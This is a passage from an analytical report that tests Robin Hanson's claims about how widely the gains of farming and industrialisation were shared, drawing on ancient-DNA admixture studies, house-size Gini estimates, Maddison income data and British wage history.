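"Learning" in the model also covers any way a forager came to farm. Some foragers may have chosen to farm, while others may have lost their hunting grounds or been threatened, and there is evidence of violence in the period. Hanson describes locals who learned fast enough to survive, which suggests successful imitation, but even the few conversions could have been forced.

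### Foragers joined late

A single learning rate for the whole expansion cannot show whether contact changed after the first meeting. Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues (2025), in *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion*, tested for such a change along the inland route from Anatolia through the Balkans to central Europe. Their simulation divided a map into cells 100 kilometres wide, each able to hold a forager population and a farmer population. Where both were present, a fraction of the foragers' genes passed to the farmers in each generation. They then compared the simulated genetic differences with those among 67 ancient people from 17 archaeological sites.

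They compared six versions of the history, which differed in whether mixing stayed constant or increased over time, and whether it was the same everywhere or changed with distance from Anatolia. The best version had an estimated probability of 77 percent against the other five. In it, mixing in each place started at zero when farmers arrived and rose to around 5 percent per generation over about 70 generations, or 1,750 years. The estimate of 70 generations is very uncertain, with a range from 2 to 136. The comparison was much better at detecting changes over time than differences between regions, partly because the oldest farmer genomes come from the places nearest Anatolia.

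This fits the later rise in forager ancestry across Europe. Tsoupas and colleagues estimated that in the northern part of the route, foragers and farmers competed for only about a fifth of their resources. Early farmers may have settled on land that foragers seldom used. On this account, many foragers survived the farmers' arrival because the two groups wanted different land, and foragers joined the farmers only over dozens of generations.

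A few communities still had mostly forager ancestry late in the Neolithic. LaPolice and colleagues cite people from Blätterhöhle, a cave in Germany, with up to 85 percent forager ancestry. Farmers seem to have rarely joined forager groups. Foragers in Atlantic France and Scandinavia who lived at the same time as nearby farmers had no detectable farmer ancestry.

### Where foragers did take up farming

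Europe's farmers were themselves descended from foragers who had taken up farming. In *Late Pleistocene human genome suggests a local origin for the first farmers*, Feldman, Fernández-Domínguez and colleagues (2019) inferred from the genome of a person who lived in Anatolia before farming that central Anatolia's first farmers descended from local people. *The spatiotemporal patterns of major human admixture events during the European Holocene* likewise describes early Anatolian farmers as descended mostly from Anatolian foragers and to a lesser extent from people related to the first farmers of Iran. At Boncuklu, a village in central Anatolia more than 10,000 years old, people farmed on a small scale while still hunting and gathering.

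Farming also began separately among genetically different populations in several parts of the Fertile Crescent, the arc of land from the eastern Mediterranean to Iran. It then spread within southwest Asia without any large change in ancestry. Because several groups started farming, the gains would have been more widely shared than if only one had, even if nobody outside had copied them.

LaPolice and colleagues showed that farming can spread mainly through migration without carrying the first farmers' ancestry far. This happened in their model when foragers learned to farm at a rate of 0.5 to 10 percent a year, because the farmers who reached distant regions were mostly descendants of converts. The lack of genetic change in southwest Asia therefore does not establish that ideas travelled while people stayed put, although geneticists have usually read it that way. *The genomic footprints of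 migration*, a 2025 review, adds that a migration can also go undetected if the migrants were genetically similar to the locals. Either way, the locals' descendants shared in the transition, so Hanson's claim about sharing holds for southwest Asia, though the evidence that they did so by copying at a distance is weaker.

In the South Caucasus, too, newcomers and locals mixed early. *The rise and transformation of Bronze Age pastoralists in the Caucasus* reports that immigrant farmers assimilated rapidly there from about 6000 BC, whereas those in Europe had limited contact with foragers.

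Both outcomes occurred in Morocco. Simões, Günther and colleagues (2023), in *Northwest African Neolithic initiated by migrants from Iberia and Levant*, sequenced DNA from people at two early farming sites there. At Kaf Taht el-Ghar, near the Strait of Gibraltar, the farmers were mostly descended from migrants, with about 72 percent Anatolian, 10 percent European forager and 18 percent local ancestry. At Ifri n'Amr o'Moussa, further inland, people with almost entirely local ancestry grew barley and made pottery similar to the migrants'. The two communities overlapped for at least 300 years. Lipson, Ringbauer and colleagues (2025), in *High continuity of forager ancestry in the Neolithic of the eastern Maghreb*, later detected 5 to 10 percent European farmer ancestry in two of the more recent inland people, so the separation was not complete. The inland site is the clearest case of the process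 Hanson described, in which local people took up much of the new way of life from neighbours and kept nearly all of their own ancestry.

It did not protect them for good. Within a few centuries, herders related to people of the Levant, the eastern Mediterranean coast, arrived in Morocco. These newcomers contributed about three-quarters of the ancestry at one site from about 6,400 years ago, according to Simões and colleagues, or up to about half, according to Lipson and colleagues.

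Further east, in Tunisia, more of the local forager ancestry survived. Lipson and colleagues studied five people from Doukanet el Khoutifa, who lived roughly 7,000 to 6,350 years ago. Two had about 92 percent local forager ancestry, and the other three about 76 percent. These people kept sheep or goats and some cattle, but archaeologists have found no domestic plants at the site, and its residents continued to eat land snails, as earlier foragers had. With only five individuals, the percentages could easily change as more genomes become available, but even a large error would leave Tunisia far from the European pattern.

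Hanson's other two examples, Africa and Bali, mainly concern different expansions. Bantu-speaking farmers spread from west-central Africa over much of the continent's centre, east and south. Austronesian-speaking farmers spread from Taiwan through the islands of Southeast Asia. Both fit Peter Bellwood's thesis in *First Farmers* that, as Khan summarises it in *The day of the farmer*, the first groups to farm grew rapidly and then replaced most groups that did not. But a large migration can end with almost any mixture of ancestry, depending on how many locals join at each step, so the European figures can't test Hanson's 20 to 50 percent for these regions. Testing it requires genomes from before and after farmers reached each place, and the Moroccan evidence shows that an average over a whole continent could mislead.

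### Counting the foragers

Whether a forager share of 20 percent is a relative gain or loss depends, as with the Neanderthals, on how many foragers there were beforehand. They may have been few, because foragers need far more land per person than farmers do.

If there are *r* farmers for every forager at the start, foragers make up 1/(1 + *r*) of the population. If their share of later ancestry is *a*, their relative gain is *a* × (1 + *r*). The table shows this gain for the two forager ancestry shares reported for Europe.

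| Farmers per forager at the start | Forager share before | Relative gain if 10% of later ancestry | Relative gain if 20% of later ancestry |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.07 (future farmers hold 200 of 3,000 km, before anyone farms) | 93% | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 1.4 (start of the model by LaPolice and colleagues) | 41% | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| 5 (equal areas, ratio from Tsoupas and colleagues) | 17% | 0.60 | 1.2 |
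| 20 (equal areas, density ratio in the model by LaPolice and colleagues) | 5% | 2.1 | 4.2 |

The foragers' result ranges from a loss of almost nine-tenths of their share to a fourfold gain. The ratio of 5 comes from genetic data and has a likely range of 3 to 7. It compares effective population sizes, which can differ from headcounts. Earlier simulation studies had assumed ratios of 10 to 30. All these ratios describe land that already holds as many farmers as it can feed. But the first farmers to enter a valley were probably few, and the local foragers may have outnumbered them. Foragers who joined them then on equal terms would have shared in all the later growth and contributed much more than 20 percent of the ancestry.

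The first row has the best starting point for Hanson's question, which is how a group's share changed over the whole transition. Before the transition, the future farmers were just another group of foragers. They had already multiplied by the time they set out for Europe, so a count that begins then leaves out much of their gain. In the first row, their relative gain is 12 to 13.5, against 0.11 to 0.21 for everyone else. Hanson's own figures for later ancestry would have given everyone else 0.54 to 0.86. These numbers are only illustrative, because the 200 kilometres are a modelling convenience, but the European foragers' loss falls within the range of most of the estimates for Neanderthals. On this evidence, farming in western Europe may have been no more equal than the replacement of the Neanderthals. Adding the lands east of the Black Sea–Baltic line, or Tunisia, would make farming look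 more equal again.

Foragers did better in absolute numbers than as a share of later ancestry. If farming raised a region's population twentyfold and foragers contributed 20 percent of the later ancestry, the total amount of forager ancestry quadrupled. If the population rose fivefold and the foragers' share was 10 percent, the total halved.

To choose between the rows, archaeologists would need to know the sizes of three populations: the Anatolian foragers whose descendants became Europe's farmers, the European foragers living in each region when farmers arrived, and the first farmers to settle there. To judge farming as a whole, they would need the same figures for Africa and Asia. They would also have to weight each region by its population, because a region where nearly all the locals took up farming adds little to the total if hardly anyone lived there.

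## Who was better off in farming societies?

The relative gain of Europe's first farmers, perhaps twelvefold on the illustrative figures above, measures how many descendants they had but not how well they lived. *The Origins of Enduring Economic Inequality* (Bowles and Fochesato, 2024) concludes from earlier studies of skeletons that the first farmers tended to be smaller and less healthy than the hunter-gatherers they replaced.

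### Shorter bodies and more people

Children who are often hungry or ill grow into shorter adults, so archaeologists use height as a rough measure of living standards. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a systematic review that found that height fell in 14 separate analyses, from Europe, Africa, the Middle East, Asia and the Americas. But in some regions height stayed about the same or increased, and in others it rose slightly before a long decline. In *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016) studied 407 adult skeletons from central and southeastern Europe and found impaired growth followed by 6,000 years of gradual recovery.

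Early farmers ate a narrower range of nutrients than foragers and ran a higher risk of famine, according to *Evolution of Lactase Persistence*. Living in permanent settlements also exposed them to more infections. *The Elevated Susceptibility to Diabetes in India* reports enamel defects, a sign of interrupted growth in childhood, in teeth from the period when farming emerged in India.

Both height and enamel defects are hard to interpret. In Europe, part of the fall in height was genetic, because most early farmers there descended from Anatolian migrants who replaced much of the earlier population. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* predicted ancient people's height from their DNA and found that European foragers carried genes for tallness and that predicted height dropped sharply when farming arrived. Enamel defects can instead understate poor health, because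 a healed defect shows that the child survived. A group in which sick children died quickly could leave healthier-looking teeth. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* also points to a growing number of studies in which foragers and farmers differed less than expected in body size, diet and infectious disease.

The evidence on workload is thinner. Some studies of bones find that physical activity changed markedly with farming, and others find little difference. Bowles and Fochesato think farming at first probably produced no more calories per hour of work than foraging. The excavators of Abu Hureyra, an early farming village on the Euphrates, doubted that foragers in a productive place would have willingly started growing their staple food, because growing it took too much effort for the calories it returned.

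Farming produced far more food from each piece of land, but the economist Thomas Malthus explained in 1798 why this need not make anyone better off. Suppose a valley feeds 100 foragers just well enough for births to balance deaths, and farming then doubles the valley's food. At first everyone has twice as much, so more children survive. If the population then grows at 1 percent a year, it reaches 200 in about 70 years, and each person has only as much food as before farming. Hanson's doubling time of 1,000 years for the farming era equals growth of only 0.07 percent a year, so population could easily keep up with improvements in farming. He expects a similar pressure to hold ems' wages near subsistence.

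This explains a return to the old standard of living, but not a fall below it. One possible cause of a fall is that settled women have children at shorter intervals than mobile women. If births are higher at every level of food supply, the population stops growing only when hunger or disease has raised deaths to match. Because each death from infection leaves more food for the survivors, farmers may have been sicker than foragers without being hungrier. The first few generations of farmers may also have lived well, though a sample of skeletons spread over many centuries would hardly show it.

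### Measuring wealth from houses

Average living standards don't show how equally people shared what they had. For societies without written records, archaeologists usually estimate inequality from house sizes, using the Gini coefficient. It is 0 when all households have the same amount and close to 1 when one household has nearly everything. The coefficient is the average difference in house size between all pairs of households, including each household paired with itself, divided by twice the mean house size.

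In a hamlet with five houses of 20, 20, 20, 40 and 100 square metres, the mean is 40. The differences between the ten pairs of houses add up to 360, or 720 if each pair counts in both directions. Dividing 720 by the 25 possible pairings, which include each house paired with itself, gives 28.8. Dividing that by 80, twice the mean, gives a Gini of 0.36.

A family may have a large house because it stores big harvests, holds a ceremonial office, or has many members. Kohler, Bogaard and Ortman (2025), in *Introducing the Special Feature on housing differences and inequality*, treat inequality in house size as a minimum estimate of wealth inequality, and say that house size may track income better than accumulated wealth. Where written records exist, they roughly agree with the estimates from houses. Inscriptions from the Greek island of Delos give a wealth Gini of 0.51, compared with 0.54 from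 its houses. For the Aztec capital Tenochtitlan, Spanish documents give an income Gini of 0.8, compared with 0.75 from its houses.

The method misses people who had no house of their own, such as slaves, and it doesn't directly measure land or livestock. It also understates inequality in small samples. If one of five households owned everything, the formula would give 0.8, not 1. Fochesato and Bowles (2026), in *Accounting for uncertainty and bias in archaeological and historical evidence*, correct for these and other problems by drawing 10,000 combinations of plausible adjustments for each site. For Mesopotamia under the Akkadian kings, around 2250 BC, they get a Gini of 0.70 with a 95 percent range of 0.51 to 0.88. With ranges that wide, a difference between two sites means little, and only averages over many sites are informative.

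### Four thousand years of fairly equal farmers

Bowles and Fochesato collected 185 such estimates for western Eurasia from the end of the last ice age to the Roman Empire, based on houses, storage space, land and grave goods. The average Gini was 0.355 for farmers who worked with hoes and 0.307 for foragers, though there were only four forager sites. When the researchers shuffled the forager and farmer labels at random, a gap at least this large appeared 24 percent of the time, so these data are only weak evidence that farming itself made wealth more unequal.

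Lasting inequality at modern levels, which Bowles and Fochesato put at a Gini coefficient of about 0.7, came at least four millennia after farming began. Earlier peaks were rare and short. They suggest that many early farmers resisted the concentration of wealth. At Çatalhöyük, a large early village in Anatolia, only 30 percent of households had a big millstone. People smashed these stones when they left a house, long before the stones wore out, which kept them from passing to the next generation. The village's Gini still rose from 0.21 to about 0.50 within a few centuries, and people eventually abandoned the site.

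Bowles and Fochesato attribute the later, lasting rise in inequality to the ox-drawn plough. When families farmed with hoes, their harvests depended mainly on how many workers they had, which varied little between families. Estimates vary, but an ox team let a household prepare between two and fifteen times as much land. Land then became the limit on production, and families could accumulate land and oxen over generations, unlike strength or skill.

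Their model of inheritance shows why this matters. Each generation's wealth depends partly on its parents' wealth and partly on luck, such as harvests, theft and illness. If β is the percentage by which a child's wealth rises when the parents' wealth rises by 1 percent, inequality settles at

(variance of luck) / (1 − β²)

where inequality is the variance of the logarithm of wealth. Anthropologists' data on recent small-scale societies give a β of about 0.09 for hoe farmers and 0.61 for plough farmers and herders. The first value multiplies the effect of luck by 1.01 and the second by about 1.6. Bowles and Fochesato attribute 35 percent of the rise in inequality to stronger inheritance, 52 percent to bigger strokes of luck, and the remainder to the two together. Luck mattered more, they suggest, because plough farmers relied on fewer crops and shared less food.

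### What an ox team does to wages

A simplified version of their production model shows how oxen move income away from workers. Ten people with hoes harvest 100 sacks of grain from a fixed area. The harvest varies with land to the power 0.3 and work to the power 0.7, and each unit of labour, land or oxen earns its owner what one more unit would add to the harvest. On these assumptions, workers receive 70 sacks and landowners 30. If ox teams then do the work of 30 more people, the amount of work quadruples and the harvest grows by a factor of 4^0.7, or 2.64.

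| Sacks of grain | Hoes only | Oxen, same land | Oxen, four times the land |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Total harvest | 100 | 264 | 400 |
| Ten workers | 70 | 46 | 70 |
| Landowners | 30 | 79 | 120 |
| Ox owners, before feed | 0 | 139 | 210 |
| Workers' share | 70% | 17.5% | 17.5% |

On the same land, the harvest more than doubles but the workers lose a third of their income, because oxen now do most of the work that made their labour valuable. If there is enough spare land to expand fourfold, the workers earn as much as before and only their share falls. A family with its own fields and oxen earns income from its land, oxen and labour, so the people who lose are those with only their labour. These numbers are invented, and Bowles and Fochesato make a weaker claim about real wages, which is that workers' consumption probably did not rise in proportion to what each worker produced.

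Few families had the means to start ploughing. A plough needed two trained oxen, which in Mesopotamia ate as much barley as farmers set aside for the next year's seed, and a family needed at least five hectares to make keeping them worthwhile. But even at Çatalhöyük the richest household had three times the average wealth. A household that rich could have started ploughing and then acquired its neighbours' fields by agreement, because land was worth more to someone with a plough. The neighbours could go back to farming with hoes only if there was other good land within walking distance.

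Evidence from the upper Mun Valley in Thailand fits this account, although the scarce asset there was not always land. Inequality in grave goods rose when some families gained control of the bronze trade, and fell about eight generations later, probably because bronze became easier to get. Inequality rose again when the monsoon weakened and farmers had to irrigate their rice.

Bowles and Fochesato call much of their account plausible conjecture, and they don't think ploughs alone were enough to make inequality last. In a 2025 Santa Fe Institute news release, Bowles says that lasting inequality also required the state. Wealth gaps had widened before states appeared, but early governments helped protect them, and slavery turned labour into property that owners could leave to their heirs.

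### Scarce land without ploughs

In a much larger study, *Economic inequality is fueled by population scale, land-limited production, and settlement hierarchies*, Kohler, Bogaard and colleagues (2025) attribute less of the inequality to the plough. They compared about 47,000 houses at 1,173 sites around the world, and dated each site by how long after the local start of farming people lived there. The average Gini was 0.22 before farming, 0.25 in the first 1,500 years after farming began, 0.33 in the next 1,500 and 0.37 after 4,500 years. These figures are lower than Bowles and Fochesato's, who adjust theirs upwards for missing people and for kinds of wealth that houses don't show, so only the trends are comparable.

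Nearly all of the increase occurred in places that belonged to a hierarchy of villages, towns and cities, and it was largest in those at the top. Small independent settlements stayed at about 0.25, whether or not they farmed. Kohler and colleagues use a settlement's place in the hierarchy as a proxy for the number of people in its network. They suggest that some households in the leading towns profited from trade, taxes and contacts that villagers lacked, and that both the richest and the poorest people may have moved there. *Changes in agglomeration and productivity are poor predictors of inequality*, a companion study by Ortman, suggests that population growth is not the whole explanation.

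Scarce land was also associated with higher inequality worldwide. Ploughing animals were associated with higher inequality in the first 1,500 years after farming began, but with slightly lower inequality over the whole sample, though confidence in the latter result is low. The plough explanation could still be right, because the analysis estimates the effect of each factor with the others, including land scarcity, held fixed. If ploughs raised inequality by making land scarce, most of their effect would be attributed to land scarcity.

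The Americas are a better test, because people there had no plough animals. *Labor, land, and the global dynamics of economic inequality* (Bogaard, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) found an average Gini of 0.24 at 734 sites where labour limited production and 0.39 at 442 sites where land did. The land-limited sites in South America averaged 0.49, higher than those in Europe or Asia. Farmers there had used terraces, drainage and irrigation to create more good land, and these improvements were valuable and could be inherited. The plough was therefore one of several ways land became scarce.

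This complicates Hanson's comparison between transitions, because farming had different effects at different times. In western Europe, it first changed whose descendants populated the land, while households within each village stayed nearly equal. Large gaps between households appeared thousands of years later, when land had replaced labour as the scarce input. Someone looking at the wealth of farming villages in 5000 BC would have had little reason to predict the estates of the Bronze Age. The way a new technology first divides wealth is therefore a poor guide to how it will divide wealth later, unless we know what it will make scarce.

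### Can house sizes measure inequality?

In *The mismeasure of human history?*, a 2024 response to Bowles and Bogaard, the archaeologist David Wengrow accepts that farming did not by itself create inequality but doubts that floor areas and grave goods can show what did. Some peoples of northwestern California buried a chief's treasures with him so that his heirs would have to start afresh, yet an archaeologist would infer hereditary wealth from the rich graves.

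His strongest example concerns large houses. Among the Iroquois, women's collectives managed a household's wealth. On the Pacific Northwest Coast, similarly impressive houses held nobles, commoners and hereditary slaves, and slaves may have made up a quarter of the population. These were fishing and foraging societies, and the archaeologist Kenneth Ames traced slavery there back almost 4,000 years. Kohler and colleagues' data include 16 settlements from this coast, with Ginis of at most 0.38. These Ginis measure differences between houses, so they miss inequality between masters and slaves who lived in the same house.

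Wengrow also objects that Tepe Gawra, a mound of two hectares, counts as much in the graphs as Tell Brak, a city of 130 hectares. Fochesato and Bowles's 2026 method partly addresses this by adjusting every estimate to a standard population of 1,000 households, but they describe their concerns in that paper as entirely statistical. Bogaard and colleagues' definition of "land-limited" covers herds and slaves as well as fields, so it can include the African cattle kingdoms that Wengrow mentions. But the definition is so broad that almost any heritable property fits the theory. The archaeologist Gary Feinman defends the use of house size in Popular Science's *Inequality isn’t inevitable, according to ‘unprecedented’ archeology study*, saying that in the Valley of Oaxaca in Mexico, larger houses almost always had thicker walls and more special features.

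That supports house size as a measure of prosperity, but Wengrow's main concern is power over other people, which is closer to what this report calls influence. The economist Brad DeLong raises a related doubt in *The Origin & Future of Economic Inequality*. Bowles finds no clear trend in wealth Ginis since the Bronze Age, despite enormous changes in technology and government. DeLong argues that if the measure hardly moved through those changes, it may not be a good summary of how people lived. A Gini is calculated as if everyone were equally likely to deal with everyone else. In a society where most dealings run through a few rich people, those people can boss others about far more, even if the Gini is the same.

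## How widely were the gains of industrialisation shared?

Hanson first based his case that industry was more equal than farming on a count of descendants. *History of Transition Inequality* puts Western Europeans at 18 percent of the world's people in 1500 and their descendants at no more than half of people today, a relative gain of up to 2.8 times. Both percentages need checking.

### Western Europe's descendants

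The economist Angus Maddison estimated that Western Europe had about 57 million of the world's 438 million people in 1500, or 13 percent. He put the region's share of world output at about 18 percent, so Hanson may have used that figure by mistake. Starting from 13 percent raises the relative gain to 3.8.

Hanson's other figure counts anyone with some Western European ancestor, which gives a very different answer from ancestry share, the measure used above for farming. A rough count of ancestry share adds 400 million people in Western Europe, 250 million people of Western European descent in North America, Australia and New Zealand, and half the ancestry of Latin America's 650 million people. The total is 975 million of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people, or 12 percent. A similar count for 1913, near the height of European emigration, gives about 22 percent.

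| Rule for counting Western Europeans | Share in 1500 | Later share | Their relative gain | Everyone else's |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Any ancestor, Hanson's figures | 18% | 50% | 2.8 | 0.61 |
| Any ancestor, Maddison's starting share | 13% | 50% | 3.8 | 0.57 |
| Ancestry share in 1913 | 13% | 22% | 1.7 | 0.90 |
| Ancestry share today | 13% | 12% | 0.9 | 1.0 |

Europe's population grew early, because death rates fell while families were still large, and more than 50 million people left for other continents. Death rates later fell in Asia, Africa and Latin America too, and populations there grew even faster. Western Europeans' share of the world's population therefore rose until about the First World War and has since lost all of that gain.

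Britain alone did better. It had less than 1 percent of the world's people in 1500, so if British ancestry made up 3 percent of humanity's today, its share would have more than tripled. The estimated advantage of the first movers depends on who is counted among them, and Hanson counted a broad group.

Industrialisation still looks far more equal by ancestry than farming did in western Europe. The population outside the leading region has kept about the same share of humanity, whereas the illustrative figures for Europe's foragers were 0.11 to 0.21. The comparison favours industrialisation, though, because it covers the whole world for industrialisation but only one continent for farming.

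The Indigenous peoples of the Americas may have done about as badly as those foragers. Estimates of their population before Columbus range from under 10 million to over 100 million. If there were 60 million, they made up 13 percent of humanity. If a third of Latin American ancestry is Indigenous, their share is now about 2.6 percent, a relative gain of 0.2. If there were only about 20 million before Columbus, as Maddison assumed, the relative gain would be 0.6.

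Most of the deaths, from epidemics, war and forced labour, came before 1650, more than a century before the first cotton mills. By starting in 1500, Hanson mixes the effects of conquest with those of industry. Industry also brought some losses. The economists Acemoglu and Johnson point out in *Power and Progress* (2022) that the railways across the United States led to expropriation, forced removal and further population decline for Indigenous peoples.

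### The income gap widened, then partly closed

The total gain is enormous when measured by prosperity, Hanson's later yardstick for industry. World output per person rose by 1,271 percent between 1820 and 2020, to almost fourteen times its starting level, according to the Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024). Bolt, Timmer and van Zanden (2014), in *GDP per capita since 1820*, found a tenfold rise by 2010 and stressed that regions had shared in it unevenly.

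The table uses Maddison's last estimates, from 2010. Each entry is British income per person divided by income per person in the other place.

| Compared with | 1820 | 1950 | 1990 | 2008 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Western Europe | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| China | 3 | 15 | 9 | 3.5 |
| India | 3 | 11 | 13 | 8 |
| Africa | 4 | 8 | 11 | 13 |

Western Europe caught up with Britain, as Hanson wrote. India and China fell from a third of the British level to less than a tenth before they began to recover. More than a third of humanity lives in those two countries, so their growth since 1990 has done much to narrow the global gap. Africa, however, was further behind in 2008 than in 1990.

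Britain industrialised first but did not keep its lead. The United States and the other big settler countries had the highest incomes of any region from 1870 onwards, according to VoxEU's *Rebasing 'Maddison'*. Western Europe's income was 60 to 70 percent of the American level between 1870 and 1914. That share fell to its lowest point in 1950 and returned to its earlier level around 1970. Eastern Europe did not start gaining on the leaders until 1930.

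The older entries are much less certain than the newer ones. Historians work backwards from a modern comparison of prices. If a country's income per person was $2,000 in 1990 and had quadrupled since 1900, they infer $500 for 1900, so an error in either number carries over. Bolt and van Zanden give the 1820 estimates for Latin America, Africa, the Middle East and South Asia their lowest grade for quality, and call the estimates for most of sub-Saharan Africa before 1950 highly speculative. They also accept a lower growth rate for China since 1952, which raises its estimated income in the 1950s, so the fifteenfold gap in the table is probably too large. Chinese income per person also fell by about a third in the eighteenth century, so part of the gap with Britain opened before industry had changed much anywhere.

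Poorer countries may no longer be catching up. The World Bank reported in June 2025 that growth in developing economies had slowed from about 6 percent a year in the 2000s to less than 4 percent in the 2020s. In January 2026 it said that about a quarter of those economies still had lower incomes per person than in 2019.

Gains in life expectancy spread faster than gains in income. In the first decade of the twentieth century, life expectancy at birth was about 23 years in India, less than half the English figure. It is now about 72 in India and 81 in Britain, while British income per person is still several times India's. One reason is that vaccines, clean water and antibiotics cost far less than building an industrial economy. Life expectancies also converged partly because nobody has found a way to raise the average to 150, whereas incomes have no obvious ceiling.

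### Losses behind the leaders' gains

Some of Britain's gains came at other people's expense, though scholars disagree about how much. The comparison so far does not account for this.

Early in the eighteenth century, India's hand spinners were regarded as the most productive in the world, and their yarn as the best. Spinning 100 pounds of raw cotton by hand took them more than 50,000 hours of work. British machines cut this to 2,000 hours in 1780 and 300 by about 1795 (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024, *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*). Britain had also restricted imports of cotton cloth to protect its wool and silk makers. The historian Paul Bairoch estimated that India's share of world manufacturing fell from about a quarter in 1750 to under 3 percent in 1880.

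Much of that fall reflects growth elsewhere, so it overstates the loss of work inside India. Many Indian weavers stayed in business by switching to cheap machine-made yarn, and Indian buyers gained from cheaper cloth. Other historians trace the early part of the decline to the break-up of the Mughal empire. None of this helped the spinners, because machines had driven down the price of the yarn they made.

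Estimates of what Britain took from India through taxes and trade differ even more. The economist Utsa Patnaik estimated about $45 trillion for 1765 to 1938, while Maddison thought the yearly transfer was around 1 percent of Indian income. Most of the gap comes from interest. Patnaik compounded past transfers at 5 percent a year up to the present, a rate that turns one pound taken 200 years ago into more than 17,000 pounds. Her figure is what the money could have grown to if someone had invested it continuously for two centuries, which is a very demanding assumption. But even 1 percent of income a year is a serious loss to a country that can save only a few percent of its income.

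British mills also depended on slavery. The American cotton crop grew from 2 million pounds in 1791 to 182 million in 1821, most of it picked by enslaved people, and it became Lancashire's main supply. Slave traders forced about 12.5 million Africans onto ships across the Atlantic, and nearly 2 million of them died on the way. Economic historians have argued since the 1940s about how much slavery contributed to British industry. Stephan Heblich, Stephen Redding and Hans-Joachim Voth estimated in 2022 that investing wealth from the slave trade and plantations had raised Britain's national income by about 3.5 percent by the 1830s, and that most of the benefit went to owners of capital.

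Slavery could have contributed only modestly to British income while inflicting an immense loss on the enslaved. Average output per person can't measure that loss because it covers only the people alive at each date. Someone who died on a slave ship drops out of the calculation, and the descendants of those who survived are counted later with whatever income they have.

### Engels' pause

British workers also waited a long time for their share of the gains. Friedrich Engels wrote in 1845 that industrialists were growing rich on the misery of wage earners, and Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, named this period of lagging wages after him. Between 1780 and 1840, by the figures Allen used, output per worker rose by 46 percent but the average real wage (pay adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12 percent. The worst stretch was 1800 to 1830, when output per worker grew by 0.63 percent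 a year and real wages did not grow. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by another 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent.

Other scholars have produced quite different numbers for the first period. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, compares several of them and corrects the output figure.

| Change in Britain, 1780 to 1840 | Rise |
|---|---:|
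| Output per worker, as Allen gave it | 46% |
| Output per worker, as Crafts corrects it | 39% |
| Real wages, Feinstein | 12% |
| Real wages, Feinstein's pay with Allen's prices | 18% |
| Real wages, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wages, Clark | 46.5% |

The lowest wage series shows a long pause in wage growth. The highest shows no pause, and Gregory Clark has argued that workers were the winners of the industrial revolution. The series differ partly because employers' records usually give pay by the day, and nobody knows how many days a labourer worked in a year. Humphries and Weisdorf, in *Unreal wages*, avoided this problem by using the pay of people hired by the year, and concluded that earlier estimates had understated workers' incomes during the industrial revolution. Allen finds Clark's series unconvincing, and Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either of the optimistic series.

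Crafts nevertheless disputes Allen's conclusion, using Allen's side of the wage evidence. His argument depends on which prices wages are compared with. Suppose a mill pays its workers 10 percent more, bread becomes 10 percent dearer, and cloth becomes 20 percent cheaper. A worker who spends everything on bread is no better off, but the mill now has to sell 37.5 percent more cloth to pay for the same hour of work (1.10 divided by 0.80). Economists call wages measured against the prices of what workers buy the consumption wage, and wages measured against the price of what they make the product wage. The consumption wage is the right measure for living standards, and the product wage is the right one for how employers and workers divide what they produce.

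By 1850 the product wage was 65 percent above its 1780 level and output per worker was 54 percent above. Labour's share of national income must therefore have been about 7 percent higher than in 1780 (1.65 divided by 1.54). Crafts estimates that it rose from 56 percent in 1800 to 60 percent in 1860, whereas Allen estimated that it fell to 44 percent. Profits grew from 17 percent of national income in 1770 to 31 percent in 1860, but on Crafts's figures this was offset by a fall in landowners' share.

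On this account, workers' living standards stagnated because the goods they made fell in price while food did not. Cotton goods were 42 percent of British exports by 1814–1816, and between 1801 and 1840 Britain's export prices fell by 44 percent relative to its import prices. Foreign buyers of cheap cloth got part of the gain, which a comparison of British wages and profits leaves out.

Crafts also thinks slow wage growth was a better result than it looks. He and a colleague had estimated that before industrialisation, Britain could support population growth of just under 0.5 percent a year without wages falling. From 1770 to 1820 the population grew by 1.13 percent a year. In the pre-industrial economy, growth that fast would have reduced real wages by about 25 percent, but real wages rose by about 12 percent. Britain was beginning to escape the population pressure on wages that Malthus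 had described.

### What happened to the hand spinners

Average wages leave out people who have lost their work. Schneider's *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, a summary of his 2026 article, estimates that around 1770 about 700,000 people in Britain, 8 percent of the population and nearly all of them women, spun yarn by hand. Women spun at home between other jobs, especially in the months when farms needed no workers. Within a few decades, machines replaced nearly all hand spinning. The factory work that replaced it employed less than 1 percent of the population in 1851, and more than half of those workers were men and boys.

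Schneider found evidence that growing trade did not soon absorb the displaced spinners, at least in the country as a whole. Historians once thought that it had. J. L. and Barbara Hammond wrote in 1919 that weavers were needed for all the cheap yarn, and Acemoglu and Johnson repeat the point. Britain kept no unemployment statistics, so Schneider compared travellers' surveys from about 1770 with the answers that 1,563 parishes gave to a government inquiry in 1834. In the later survey, 34 percent of parishes reported little or irregular work for women and 14 percent reported none. Around 1770, women could find work in all the places that appear in both sources, and only one of these places had little or irregular work. By 1834, half of them had little or irregular work.

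Both accounts may be right about different places, since weaving expanded in Lancashire, while women had spun in villages all over the country. In the 1820s the journalist William Cobbett blamed the poverty of a Gloucestershire village on machinery that had taken away its spinning work. Schneider can't say how many women never found other work, because parish officials described conditions without counting people. But his figures mean that about 7.5 percent of the population needed a new kind of work.

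### Handloom weavers, 1780 to 1850

Cotton weavers prospered from the mechanisation that ruined the spinners, and then machines replaced the weavers too. *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen 2017) estimates how many weavers there were. Acemoglu and Johnson give the weavers' weekly pay in old pence, 240 to the pound.

| Year | Handloom weavers | Power looms | Cloth woven by power | Weekly pay |
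|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1780 | 37,000 | | | |
| 1806 | 184,000 | hundreds | 0% | 240 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 14,150 | 10% | 99 |
| 1832 (pay for 1830) | 227,000 | 100,000 | 55% | 75 |
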